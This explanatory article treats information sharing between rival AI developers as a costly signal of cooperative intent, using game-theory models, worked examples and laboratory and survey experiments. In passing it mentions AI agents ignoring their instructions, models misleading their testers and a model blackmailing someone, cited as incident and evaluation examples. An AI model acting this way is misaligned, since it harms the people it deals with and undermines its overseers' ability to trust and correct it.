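# Information sharing as a costly signal of cooperative intent among rival AI developers

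## What trust problem is sharing meant to solve?

Rival AI developers share information when they give competitors, privately or by publication, knowledge they could have kept to themselves, such as a safety technique, a test result, or an account of something that went wrong. Sharing has practical uses, since a method that stops one company's model from deceiving its users may well work on another company's. It can also be evidence about the giver's intentions. A developer that gives a rival something valuable may be one that would keep a safety agreement, or it may be seeking goodwill that it intends to abuse, and the rival has to guess which. Economists and political scientists study such acts as costly signals, which reveal what a party wants because a party with different aims would lose too much by copying them.

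The rivals are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and states, above all the United States and China. Their contests overlap. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024) describes races between companies alone, between state-backed companies, and directly between states. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, likewise describes several races at once, each with its own incentives. Below, "developer" means a company or a state, because the basic logic is the same for both.

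Developers might share four kinds of information. Safety research covers how to make AI systems behave as their makers intend, including which methods failed. Evaluation results are what a developer learns by testing a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, or for bad conduct, such as misleading its testers. Incident data record what went wrong in the laboratory or in use, such as a theft, a misuse campaign, or an AI agent that ignored its instructions. Internal capability figures describe how capable a developer's unreleased systems are. A rival can learn from these figures where it stands in the race, but not what the sender would do with a lead. It learns almost nothing about the sender from a safety technique, except that the sender chose to share it.

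### Two pictures of the race

Whether sharing can build trust depends on what the rivals want. Suppose each developer can either cooperate, taking the time needed for safety, or race, cutting that time to get ahead. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Reassurance is useless there, at least if the game is played once, because a developer would still race even if it were certain that its rival would cooperate. In an assurance game, or stag hunt, each side likes mutual cooperation best and races only because it fears that the other will.

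The stag hunt comes from Rousseau, who imagined hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, ranks a hunter's outcomes from best to worst: everyone traps the stag, the hunter chases a hare while the others stay at their posts, everyone chases hares, and the hunter stays while someone else runs off. The only formal difference from a prisoner's dilemma is that the prisoner's dilemma reverses the first two. Cooperating in a stag hunt is still risky. A hunter may worry that another has misunderstood the situation, can't resist a hare, or doubts a third hunter, and Jervis points out that voicing this worry makes the others more likely to defect.

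Still, a stag hunt is preferable to a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) treat companies as the players and note that any change in incentives that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt. They add that building trust between AI companies makes the collective problem less severe.

Writers on AI disagree about which game this is. The 2026 forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes two people on the pessimistic side. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that arms control around superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) looks extremely unstable, because the incentive to break out and reach a decisive advantage is too great. Hunter Ash argues that deterrence fails as well, since a state that has stopped building AI cannot answer a rival that finishes first in secret. Dung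 and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in order to reject it. They think that its advocates may overrate the prize and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could stand in for people on most economically important mental work.)

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) call a superintelligence race between states a "trust dilemma", their term for the assurance game. They argue that states would race only if they expected superintelligence to give them a decisive military advantage. But such a powerful technology would also give rivals a reason to attack before it was finished, make any loss of control catastrophic, and free whoever controlled it from democratic checks at home. A state that took these risks seriously would prefer that nobody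 build superintelligence, as long as it could be sure the others wouldn't.

Formal models mostly find that the race can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a game in which mutual caution is stable, depending on the parameters. In the one-shot model of Abraham and colleagues, the first country to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. A cautious country has a chance x, below one half, of beating a hasty one, and if either hurries, both lose c because of the added danger. Hurrying against a cautious rival therefore changes a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B) minus c. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the first term is 2. If c is below 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 2, mutual caution is stable, but so is mutual haste, because a country whose rival is hurrying faces the danger anyway and improves its odds by hurrying too.

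In the forum post, whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on the probability that the winner loses control of the AI. If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once that probability passes 10%. How bad it would be to lose to the rival doesn't change this threshold, but it does affect how much a developer risks by holding back, and that risk is why trust matters.

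In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also consider differences in strength. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and ask when two states would pause instead. In the region they name Preemption, where the states are close to level and rate the harm from catastrophe as low, racing is the only stable outcome. In the Trust region, where the states rate that harm higher, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and the outcome depends on how well the two states can signal their intentions. In a third region, both states pause whatever the other does, and in a fourth, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up.

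Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about rival railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author weighed what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone, and if both built, and concluded in favour of building. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. The pessimists' argument that "if we don't build it, they will" leaves out the same possibility.

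None of these models can show which game the developers are in, because the boundary between the games depends on quantities that nobody can measure. But each developer acts on its own estimates. If its leaders think disaster is unlikely and the prize is enormous, a developer will have prisoner's dilemma preferences even without malice, while a competitor with graver fears will have stag hunt preferences. Neither can directly observe what the other believes. Abraham and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that both countries have the same information and perceptions, and leave private information to future work.

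### How much trust cooperation needs

The standard way to reintroduce the difficulty is to assume two types of developer. A trustworthy developer prefers to keep cooperating as long as its rival does, while an exploiter prefers to take advantage of a rival that cooperates. Each developer knows its own type but cannot observe its rival's. The numbers below are illustrative, and each is the payoff to the developer named in the row.

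| | Rival cooperates | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy developer cooperates | 4 | 0 |
| Trustworthy developer races | 3 | 1 |
| Exploiter cooperates | 4 | 0 |
| Exploiter races | 5 | 1 |

The two types of developer differ only in their payoff from racing against a cooperative rival. A trustworthy developer gets 3, less than the 4 it gets from mutual cooperation, while an exploiter gets 5. An exploiter therefore races whatever its rival does, since racing gives it 5 rather than 4 if the rival cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Two trustworthy developers face an assurance game, and two exploiters face a prisoner's dilemma. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe the same design with "benign" and "hostile" states, where a benign state doesn't know which game it is in. They use "trust" to mean the probability it assigns to the other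 state being benign.

Call that probability p, and assume for now that a trustworthy rival would cooperate. A trustworthy developer that cooperates gets 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 4p. If it races, it gets 3 with probability p and 1 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 1 + 2p. Cooperating is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 1 + 2p, or p ≥ 1/2. Below that, even a developer that sincerely wants cooperation will race, and its rival will be unable to tell it apart from an exploiter.

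The figure of one half comes from the payoffs in the table. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) call this two-type set-up canonical and derive a general cutoff from two gaps. The first is what a developer loses by cooperating with a racer instead of racing too (here 1 − 0 = 1). The second is what it gains by cooperating with a cooperator instead of exploiting it (here 4 − 3 = 1). The trust it needs is the first gap divided by the sum of both. Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for being left behind, so a state in their example needs only 1/9. If being exploited were worth −3 instead of 0 in the table above, a developer would need 4/5. This agrees with Jervis, who thought the fear of exploitation was the strongest force behind such dilemmas.

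### What an act of sharing can do to belief

The theory of how one party can learn another's type comes mainly from three sources. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed how employers who cannot observe ability might infer it from education, if education is easier for able people to get. Jervis described the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, combined these ideas by asking how mistrustful states could use costly signals to reassure each other.

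In this literature, a signal is something observable that the sender can choose to change. Spence contrasts it with an index, which the sender cannot alter, such as a job applicant's age. Published test results are a signal, while the location of a developer's headquarters is closer to an index. How informative a signal is depends on who sends it. In a separating equilibrium, trustworthy and untrustworthy developers act differently because each type does best by its own action, given what the other side infers. If only trustworthy developers share, a rival that sees a developer share can be certain that it is trustworthy. In a pooling equilibrium, both types act alike, so seeing a developer share tells a rival nothing new about its type. Which equilibrium arises depends on what sharing costs each type, and a message that costs nothing and that nobody can check tends to lead to pooling.

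Most real cases probably lie in between, and there Bayes' rule gives the right amount of belief. Take a trustworthy developer that puts the chance of its rival's being trustworthy at 0.4. As things stand it will race, because cooperating is worth 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 and racing is worth 1.8. Then the rival shares the results of its dangerous-capability tests. Suppose that 90% of trustworthy developers would do so in this situation and that 30% of exploiters would too, perhaps to lull the other side. Of 100 such rivals, 40 are trustworthy and 36 of those share; 60 are exploiters and 18 of those share. So 54 share in all, and the chance that a sharer is trustworthy is

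0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36 / 0.54 ≈ 0.67.

That is above one half. Cooperating is now worth about 2.67 and racing 2.33, so a single disclosure has changed the developer's best choice from racing to cooperating. If the rival had stayed silent, trust would have dropped to about 0.09, because only 4 trustworthy rivals keep quiet, compared with 42 exploiters.

The result is fragile because it depends on both the 90-to-30 ratio of sharing rates and the initial level of trust. If exploiters shared 60% of the time instead of 30%, trust would rise only to 0.5, leaving the developer indifferent. With the original rates but a prior of 0.2, disclosure would still be real evidence, but it would raise trust only to 0.43, which is not enough to act on.

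"Type" can also mean different things. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a signalling model of competition between two states, the private information is whether a state that had won a decisive advantage would use it to violate the other's sovereignty. A state could be careful about safety throughout the race and still be dangerous in that sense. Types can also change. Jervis warns that leaders cannot bind their successors, so good evidence about a developer today may be poor evidence about the same developer after a change of chief executive or government. Acemoglu and Wolitzky separate mistrust, which is uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities, from misperception, which is an incorrect view of what the rival has done. Incident data and capability figures may help with misperception even when they reveal little about preferences.

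Trust also has to rise on both sides. Suppose company B has shared and company A now trusts it at 0.67, while A has shared nothing and B still trusts A at only 0.4. B will race, and if A knows what B believes, A can predict this and will race too, even though it thinks B is probably trustworthy. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove more generally that when the two sides move at the same time, cooperation requires that neither mistrusts the other too much, and that mutual racing remains an equilibrium however much they trust each other. In the table, a developer that expects its rival to race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, even if it is sure that the rival would have preferred to cooperate. So even two developers that fully trust each other still need a way to coordinate their choice to cooperate.

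## When does a costly act of sharing separate trustworthy rivals from exploiters?

The example above assumed that exploiters share less often than trustworthy developers. Whether they do depends on how each type's cost of sharing compares with what it gains if the rival believes it is trustworthy.

An act of sharing separates the types completely only if it costs a trustworthy developer less than the rival's trust is worth to that developer, and costs an exploiter more than the rival's trust is worth to the exploiter. The payoff table gives these values for a rival that cooperates if the act convinces it and races otherwise. A trustworthy developer gets 4 from mutual cooperation if it convinces the rival and 1 from a mutual race if it fails, so trust is worth 3 to it. An exploiter also gets 1 if it fails, but it can get 5 by racing against a cooperative rival if it succeeds, so trust is worth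 4 to it.

If both types face the same cost, then no level of cost will lead only trustworthy developers to share. At a cost of 2, both types share, and at 5, neither does. At 3.5, only exploiters share, so a rival that understood this would treat sharing as a sign of bad faith. The problem isn't specific to these numbers, because both types get the same from mutual cooperation and from a mutual race, but an exploiter can by definition do better than mutual cooperation once its rival cooperates. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes the same difficulty between states, where the aggressive state has more to gain from calming its rivals and so will accept any fixed cost that a peaceful state would.

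Sharing separates trustworthy rivals from exploiters only if it is more costly for exploiters, just as education in Spence's job-market model is more costly for less productive workers. A developer that plans to surprise its rivals could lose more by revealing how capable its systems are than a developer with no such plan. Kydd found a more general way to create this difference, which is to make the signal a smaller piece of the cooperation that both sides want.

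### Putting part of the stakes first

Kydd's reassurance game, as Yoder and Haynes set it out, has two rounds, in each of which both sides simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or race. The payoffs follow the same pattern in both rounds, but the stakes can differ. After the first round, each side sees what the other did and revises its trust. For AI developers, the first round might be an exchange of results from dangerous-capability tests. A developer cooperates by sharing all its results, and races by taking its rival's results while withholding its own worst findings. The second round might be a joint delay to a risky training run. The model assumes that each side can see afterwards whether the other withheld anything.

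Let a be the first round's share of the total stakes and 1 − a the second's. Each round's payoffs are those in the table multiplied by that round's share. Suppose each developer initially believes there is a 0.4 chance that the other is trustworthy. In the separating equilibrium, trustworthy developers cooperate in the first round and exploiters race. In the second round, a developer cooperates only if it is trustworthy and both sides cooperated in the first.

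An exploiter that cooperates in the first round loses *a* whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 5 if the rival cooperates and 0 instead of 1 if the rival races. A trustworthy developer also loses *a* if the rival races, but it gains *a* if the rival cooperates, because it gets 4 instead of 3. The rival cooperates with probability 0.4, so the trustworthy developer's expected loss is 0.6*a* − 0.4*a* = 0.2*a*, one fifth of the exploiter's.

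What cooperation buys is trust in the second round. This trust is useful only if the rival is trustworthy, because an exploiter will race anyway. Its expected value is therefore 0.4 × 3 × (1 − a) = 1.2(1 − a) to a trustworthy developer and 0.4 × 4 × (1 − a) = 1.6(1 − a) to an exploiter. The types separate when both of these hold:

0.2a < 1.2(1 − a), which gives a < 1.2/1.4 ≈ 0.86

a > 1.6(1 − a), which gives a > 1.6/2.6 ≈ 0.62

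| Share of stakes in round one | Trustworthy: cost, value of trust | Exploiter: cost, value of trust | Who would cooperate in round one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.80 | Both types |
| 0.7 | 0.14, 0.36 | 0.70, 0.48 | Trustworthy developers only |
| 0.9 | 0.18, 0.12 | 0.90, 0.16 | Neither type |

With trust at 0.4, below the threshold of one half, two trustworthy developers would race if they had to make a single choice. If the choice is split into two rounds, with 70% of the stakes in the first, they cooperate in both. A trustworthy developer that meets an exploiter loses the first round and protects itself in the second. Including that risk, a trustworthy developer's expected payoff is 1.78, compared with 1 if everyone races in both rounds.

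At a share of 0.5, the exploiter gives up 0.5 in the first round for a chance, worth 0.8 on average, to betray its rival over the rest. Trustworthy developers would expect this, so the usual result at low stakes is that exploiters sometimes copy the signal and trustworthy developers only sometimes respond to it by cooperating. At a share of 0.9, a trustworthy developer would be risking nearly everything on a rival that it thinks is probably an exploiter, with little left to win afterwards.

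Greater trust at the outset does not always make the first round more informative. If trust is high and the early stakes are low, trustworthy developers will cooperate in the second round even after an uninformative signal. Exploiters then have an incentive to cooperate in the first round and betray in the second. As in a single round, racing throughout also remains stable at any level of trust. Kydd, followed by Yoder and Haynes, sets this outcome aside because two sides that trust each other could easily settle on something better. Mutual cooperation in the first round also helps them do so by giving both sides an obvious cue for what to do next.

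Kydd concluded from his model that states wanting only security can find signals that reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with"; when trust is lower, they need smaller first steps. With the payoffs used here, however, no first step works if the starting level of trust p is below 1/8. For p between 1/8 and one half, the types separate when a lies between 4p/(1 + 4p) and 3p/(1 + p). This window runs from 0.44 to 0.50 at p = 0.2, and its two ends meet at one third when p = 1/8.

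The difference lies in how much an exploiter gains from a successful betrayal. In the payoffs that Yoder and Haynes used to test the model, an exploiter gets the same payoff from a successful betrayal as a trustworthy player gets from mutual cooperation. Trust is then worth the same to both types, and the window stays open however low trust falls. In the table here, betrayal yields 5 and mutual cooperation yields 4, a gap large enough to close the window for very distrustful rivals. If the winner of an AI race could expect a far bigger prize, the window would close at a higher level of trust. The first step must also carry at least a third of everything at stake in this two-round game, far more than publishing a safety paper ahead of talks on superintelligence would.

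### Four kinds of cost

In Kydd's game, the cost of the signal is a missed opportunity plus a risk. In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two other kinds of cost. A sender sinks costs when it incurs them now, whatever happens later. It ties its hands when it arranges to incur costs later only if it breaks its word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, observed that these kinds differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what it does later, which leaves room for two more. Installment costs come in the future whatever the sender does. The sender incurs reducible costs now but can recover them by keeping its word.

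A developer sinks costs if it spends several staff-years building a tool for testing AI systems and then gives the tool away, because the money is gone whether or not the developer goes on to cooperate. If the project costs an exploiter the same as a trustworthy developer, the exploiter will pay whatever the trustworthy developer would, so sharing the tool doesn't separate the two.

A developer might tie its hands by signing a contract to show its rivals the test results for every model before release, with a fine if it releases one without doing so. A trustworthy developer expects never to pay the fine. An exploiter facing a cooperative rival gets 4 from keeping the contract and 5 minus the fine from breaking it, so it does better to keep the contract if the fine is above 1. Signing a contract with such a fine doesn't reveal a developer's type, because both types would sign. But the fine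 gives an exploiter a reason to behave as a trustworthy developer would, so a rival can rely on the fine without trusting the developer. A fine below 1 achieves nothing, because an exploiter would sign, break the contract and pay the fine.

A promise to staff a joint incident-reporting office for the next five years would be an installment cost. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an ally's territory, where building the base is a sunk cost and running it adds further costs over time. The receiver may discount costs that lie years ahead. It may also doubt that the sender will keep paying, in which case the sender also needs a way to tie its hands. Some installment costs do not raise this second doubt because stopping would cost more than continuing.

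A developer could create a reducible cost by depositing valuable unpublished research with a neutral custodian, who would return it if the developer kept an agreement and pass it to the rival if it didn't. *Demonstrating Restraint* proposes a similar kind of escrow between states. The arithmetic is the same as for the fine, so the deposit has to be worth more than 1 to the developer. But because the developer has already handed over the deposit, the penalty doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to punish it later.

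Quek tested all four kinds in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited online. Each read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The text described one kind of cost and put it at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". For reducible costs, X would get the whole sum back if it carried out the threat. Participants then rated how likely X was to do so, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). Their average ratings were:

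| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

The figures are best compared within each row, because the wording differed between experiments and affected the ratings even when the cost was zero. High sunk costs raised credibility by 0.85 points, high tied-hands costs by 0.46 and high reducible costs by 1.84. The 0.35 rise for installment costs could be due to chance. Low costs raised credibility only when they were reducible. For the other three kinds, the average rating was slightly lower for a low-cost signal than for a free one, but the differences were not statistically significant. This might be because, as Fearon had suggested, a half-hearted signal can make the sender seem unwilling to send a proper one. If the same holds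 for sharing, a developer that releases only a minor dataset when it could clearly share more may gain nothing by it.

The experiment measured observers' beliefs about a fictional country, and nobody's money or safety depended on their answers. In earlier games that Quek ran for real payments, senders with stronger resolve sank costs more often, so the signal was informative, but receivers were equally likely to back down with or without it.

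### Why reassurance is harder than making threats

Quek's participants judged a threat, whereas a developer that shares safety information is trying to reassure its rivals, so it is unclear how far the results carry over. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) compares the two kinds of signalling. A state making a threat wants to seem more opposed to its rival than it may really be, so that the rival will concede more, while a state offering reassurance wants to seem less opposed, so that the rival won't act against it. Yoder argues that reassurance is harder, for three reasons.

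Reassuring a rival usually costs an honest sender more than threatening one. A government that intends to fight loses nothing by saying so publicly, because it will not face the embarrassment of backing down. If it buys weapons to show its resolve, it can use them in the war. Honest senders of reassurance can rarely avoid or recover their costs in these ways. A state that reduces its forces becomes more exposed to its rival and to everyone else. Similarly, a developer that shares information with one competitor may weaken its position against a third. The more a signal costs honest senders, the weaker the signals they are willing to send, and the easier those signals are to copy. Reducible costs worked best in Quek's experiment, but Yoder finds them common in threats and scarce in reassurance, which is a reason to discount the experiment's most encouraging result.

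Tying one's hands is also less useful for reassurance than for threats. Leaders look weak at home when they back down from a threat, but they may face no penalty for breaking a promise to a rival, particularly if the public distrusts that rival. Survey experiments have found that breaking an assurance carries a smaller political penalty than backing down from a threat, or none. Allies might punish the breach, but only if they disapprove of it, matter to the sender and can credibly leave. Shareholders might react like the distrustful public if a company quietly stopped sharing with a competitor. A sharing pledge without a contract or regulator behind it may therefore do little to bind a developer.

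Changes in power also make it harder to separate trustworthy rivals from exploiters. A rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it intends to do once it is strong. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s. American observers could learn little from its cooperation with American-led institutions, because a hostile China would have cooperated too. Rising power makes threats more credible, however, since a state willing to fight today will be more willing when it is stronger. Among AI developers, openness from a company that is behind and expects to catch up is weak evidence of what it would do with a lead. The same openness from a company already in the lead would be stronger evidence, because fewer rivals could punish it for withholding information.

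The last obstacle is that the same act can have several motives. In the late nineteenth century, the United States and Britain had disputes in the Western Hemisphere that mattered much more to Washington than to London. Once the United States got its way, the two countries turned out to agree on most of what Britain cared about, so the earlier hostility had been a poor guide to how much their interests conflicted. States can also confuse others about their motives deliberately, as when Soviet leaders attributed their conduct in Eastern Europe after the Second World War to insecurity and military convenience. Bargaining states have an incentive to be frank about their priorities, because they want concessions on what matters most to them, but a developer trying to reassure its rivals has an incentive to hide its priorities. If it withholds its evaluation results, it can cite security, customer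 privacy or legal advice, and any of these might be true.

Yoder leaves open the possibility of reassurance and describes two ways a receiver can make signals more informative. It can maintain limited opposition to every rival, however friendly, or it can withdraw from some contested area and watch what the rival does with its new freedom. In terms of the separation condition, limited opposition lowers the value of trust to an exploiter, and withdrawal increases what an exploiter gives up by continuing to behave well. Both require sacrifices from the receiver, and both may offend a sincere rival.

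### Does an affordable signal usually exist?

The sharpest disagreement over these models comes from offensive realists, international relations scholars who hold that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions and so must prepare for the worst. They make what both critics and supporters call the Goldilocks argument, that conditions are rarely right for a gesture to distinguish peaceful states from hostile ones. If a state feels insecure, any gesture large enough to be convincing is too dangerous even for a peaceful state to make. If exploitation is difficult or unlikely, the gesture is safe, so hostile states will make it too.

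Optimists such as Kydd and Charles Glaser reply that a hostile state gives up more by cooperating than a peaceful one does. Both lose if the other side takes advantage of them, but only the hostile state also forgoes the gains from exploiting the other side. A peaceful state is therefore always somewhat more willing to take the risk, so there should be some size of gesture that it would make and a hostile state would not.

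The reply is right about the direction of the difference, but as the calculation above showed, the window can still vanish when trust is low and the gains from exploitation are large. Even where a window exists, the rivals have to find it. If two developers' trust in each other is 0.4, the window runs from 0.62 to 0.86, but if it is 0.25, the window runs from 0.50 to 0.60, so the two don't overlap. An exchange sized for the higher level of trust would be too risky at the lower one. Neither developer can look up the right figure for trust, and each has a reason to misstate its own.

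Yoder and Haynes tested the dispute in the laboratory. They ran 18 sessions at Purdue University with 321 participants, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played between 24 and 43 games each. The computer paired players at random and assigned each to be benign, like a trustworthy developer, or hostile, like an exploiter. Players knew their own type and whether the chance that the other was benign was one third, one half or two thirds. In the second round, a benign player earned $1 from mutual cooperation and $0.67 from exploiting a cooperator, and a hostile player earned the reverse. Mutual defection paid either type $0.33, and cooperating with a defector paid nothing. The first round's stakes ranged from one fifth of the second round's to double them. Between rounds, players guessed the other's type, earning $0.50 if they were right, and stated how sure they were.

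The mechanism worked in the direction Kydd predicted. As the first-round stakes rose, both types cooperated less, but benign players' share of the cooperative signals rose from under 60% at the lowest stakes to nearly 85% at the highest. The higher the stakes, the more a cooperative signal raised the other player's trust. Pairs of benign players were most likely to reach mutual cooperation in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

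But benign pairs cooperated far less often than the model implies. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, every benign pair should have cooperated in the second round. Averaged over the three levels of trust, the cooperation rate was just over 40% at the most favorable level of stakes. The rate peaked at 54% with high initial trust, while benign pairs with low initial trust failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time even at intermediate stakes. So initial distrust did matter, contrary to Kydd's claim that the right first step can overcome it.

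Excessive caution explains part of the shortfall. Benign players defected in the first round in 43% of the situations where they would have done better by cooperating, given how others actually played. With high trust and first-round stakes at 0.6 of the second round's, cooperating earned an average of $0.91, compared with $0.65 for defecting. Those who defected needlessly also learned less from what they saw. They identified the other player's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who had cooperated, and their trust rose less when the other player cooperated.

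Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as a theory of rational states, because a rational state cannot ignore an informative signal, but that it may describe how some people behave. This still makes reassurance harder between rational rivals, because if a sizeable minority will assume the worst whatever they see, cooperating first becomes less worthwhile for everybody. The players were students competing for about a dollar, and experienced officials or executives might reason more carefully. They would also have much more to lose, and would not know the odds or the payoffs, which the experimenters showed the students on screen.

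*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) studied observers who, unlike the laboratory players, already had opinions about the other side. It used two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. People accepted or dismissed the same evidence according to their existing outlook, whereas standard models assume that every observer reads a signal's cost in the same way. The people who had needed the least reassurance changed their minds most, so costly signals widened the differences in opinion.

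Under Bayes' rule, observers who start with different levels of trust would reach different conclusions from the same signal. Kertzer and colleagues add that sceptics may not accept that the signal was costly. Such disagreements can arise within a developer's leadership or a government. When a rival shares something valuable, leaders who already favoured cooperation may become more convinced, while those who opposed it may see a publicity exercise. Whether the disclosure changes what the receiving developer does then depends on which of them makes the decision.

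## What does sharing cost, and when is it merely self-interest?

The examples so far treated the cost of sharing as a single number. For a real developer it is the sum of two losses and two gains:

net cost = profit lost to the rival + legal and security exposure − relief from shared accident risk − rewards from third parties

The first term is what the sharer loses because its rival can build a better product or build it sooner. The second is the harm from lawsuits, investigations and attacks that a disclosure makes more likely. The third is the sharer's benefit from making a rival's system safer, since one developer's accident can hurt the others. Suppose a safety technique would lower the chance that a rival's system causes a disaster from 5% to 4%, and the disaster would reduce the sharer's payoff by 50 on the scale of the payoff table. Sharing the technique then raises the sharer's expected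 payoff by 0.5, whatever the rival thinks of it. The last term is the benefit a developer gets from regulators, customers and potential recruits for being open.

This sum excludes the rival's trust, which the sharer hopes to gain in return. With the payoffs used earlier, that trust is worth 3 to a trustworthy developer and 4 to an exploiter. The table below gives illustrative costs for two disclosures.

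| | Safety technique, either type | Capability figures, trustworthy developer | Capability figures, exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit lost to the rival | 0.4 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Legal and security exposure | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Relief from accident risk | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Rewards from third parties | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Net cost | −0.2 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

Both types of developer gain more than they lose by sharing the safety technique, so both would share it even if the rival took no notice. The rival gets a useful technique but learns nothing new about the sharer's intentions, so if its trust starts at 0.4, it stays at 0.4.

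Sharing the capability figures costs a trustworthy developer 2.0, less than the 3 it gains from trust, and costs an exploiter 4.5, more than the 4 it gains. So only trustworthy developers share them. The two developers' costs differ only in the first row, because this exploiter would give up a planned surprise. An exploiter with no surprise to lose would have the same costs as a trustworthy developer and would share too.

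### Sharing that pays for itself

AI companies have a commercial reason to share safety research with competitors. If a company's model can't do a task, customers may switch to a competitor's. But if the model blackmails someone, customers may lose confidence in every company's models, because such failures are so rare that customers can't easily tell which models are safer. So a company can gain by giving away its safety methods while keeping its capability research secret. The same reasoning suggests that companies will spend too little on safety, because much of the benefit goes to others. The commercial reason for sharing is weaker for safety research that customers notice, such as teaching a model not to refuse harmless requests, because a company that shares it may lose sales.

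Competitors have a plainer shared interest in stopping distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) describes how American companies could pool account details, network origins and patterns of use to identify Chinese distillation campaigns. Each company would be protecting its own lead, so its willingness to join would be little evidence of how it would treat the others.

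A trustworthy developer may get more relief from accident risk than an exploiter does, because a developer that fears disaster is more likely to prefer mutual caution. Suppose the safety technique brings an exploiter relief of only 0.1 instead of 0.5. Its net cost is then 0.2, while a trustworthy developer's is still −0.2. If neither expects to gain any trust, only the trustworthy developer shares, and anyone who noticed would learn a good deal about its type. But once rivals start treating sharing as a reason for trust, the exploiter will share too, because it gains something worth 4 at a net cost of 0.2. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) lists this problem under "gamification", in which people who know what a signal is used for may send it without the conduct it used to indicate.

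Rosenstock also points out that competitors, workers, consumers and regulators can draw different conclusions from the same public act. This makes published disclosures hard for a rival to interpret. If the reward for publishing the capability figures rose from 0.1 to 2.5, perhaps because it helped win a government contract, the exploiter's net cost would fall to 2.1 and it would publish too. The rival would see the same figures but could no longer infer anything from their release. Other things being equal, a disclosure made privately to a rival is better evidence of intent than a published one, because nobody else is there to reward it.

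None of this makes self-interested sharing dishonest. Rosenstock warns against assuming that a misleading signal is deliberate, since the sender may not have meant to communicate anything.

### What each kind of information gives away

Safety research often makes models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, began largely as safety research and became a standard step in building commercial chatbots. Even a report of failed methods saves a competitor months of work, though it doesn't provide a product. Publishing research on safeguards also helps attackers, because a detailed account of how a company detects misuse shows them what to avoid.

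The main danger of sharing evaluation results is that attackers will learn which defences fail and which harmful tasks a model does well. A developer can reduce this danger by fixing a weakness before describing it, or by sharing the test without the answers. Results for a model already on sale reveal less to competitors, who could test it themselves. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they used publicly released ones. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies may have feared scrutiny from regulators if they used unreleased models.

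Incident data can become evidence in court. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, was investigating both companies in September 2026 amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC had subpoenaed them by mid-October. A company's lawyers could take this as a reason to say as little as possible about the next incident, but silence is risky too. Suppose that reporting an incident would do a company 1 unit of legal harm, and that being caught hiding it would do 2. If a hidden incident has a 30% chance of coming out, the expected harm from silence is 0.6, so reporting adds only 0.4. At 60%, the expected harm from silence is 1.2, so reporting does a company less harm whatever its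 intentions. Promptly reporting an incident is therefore weak evidence of good intentions if journalists were about to publish the story.

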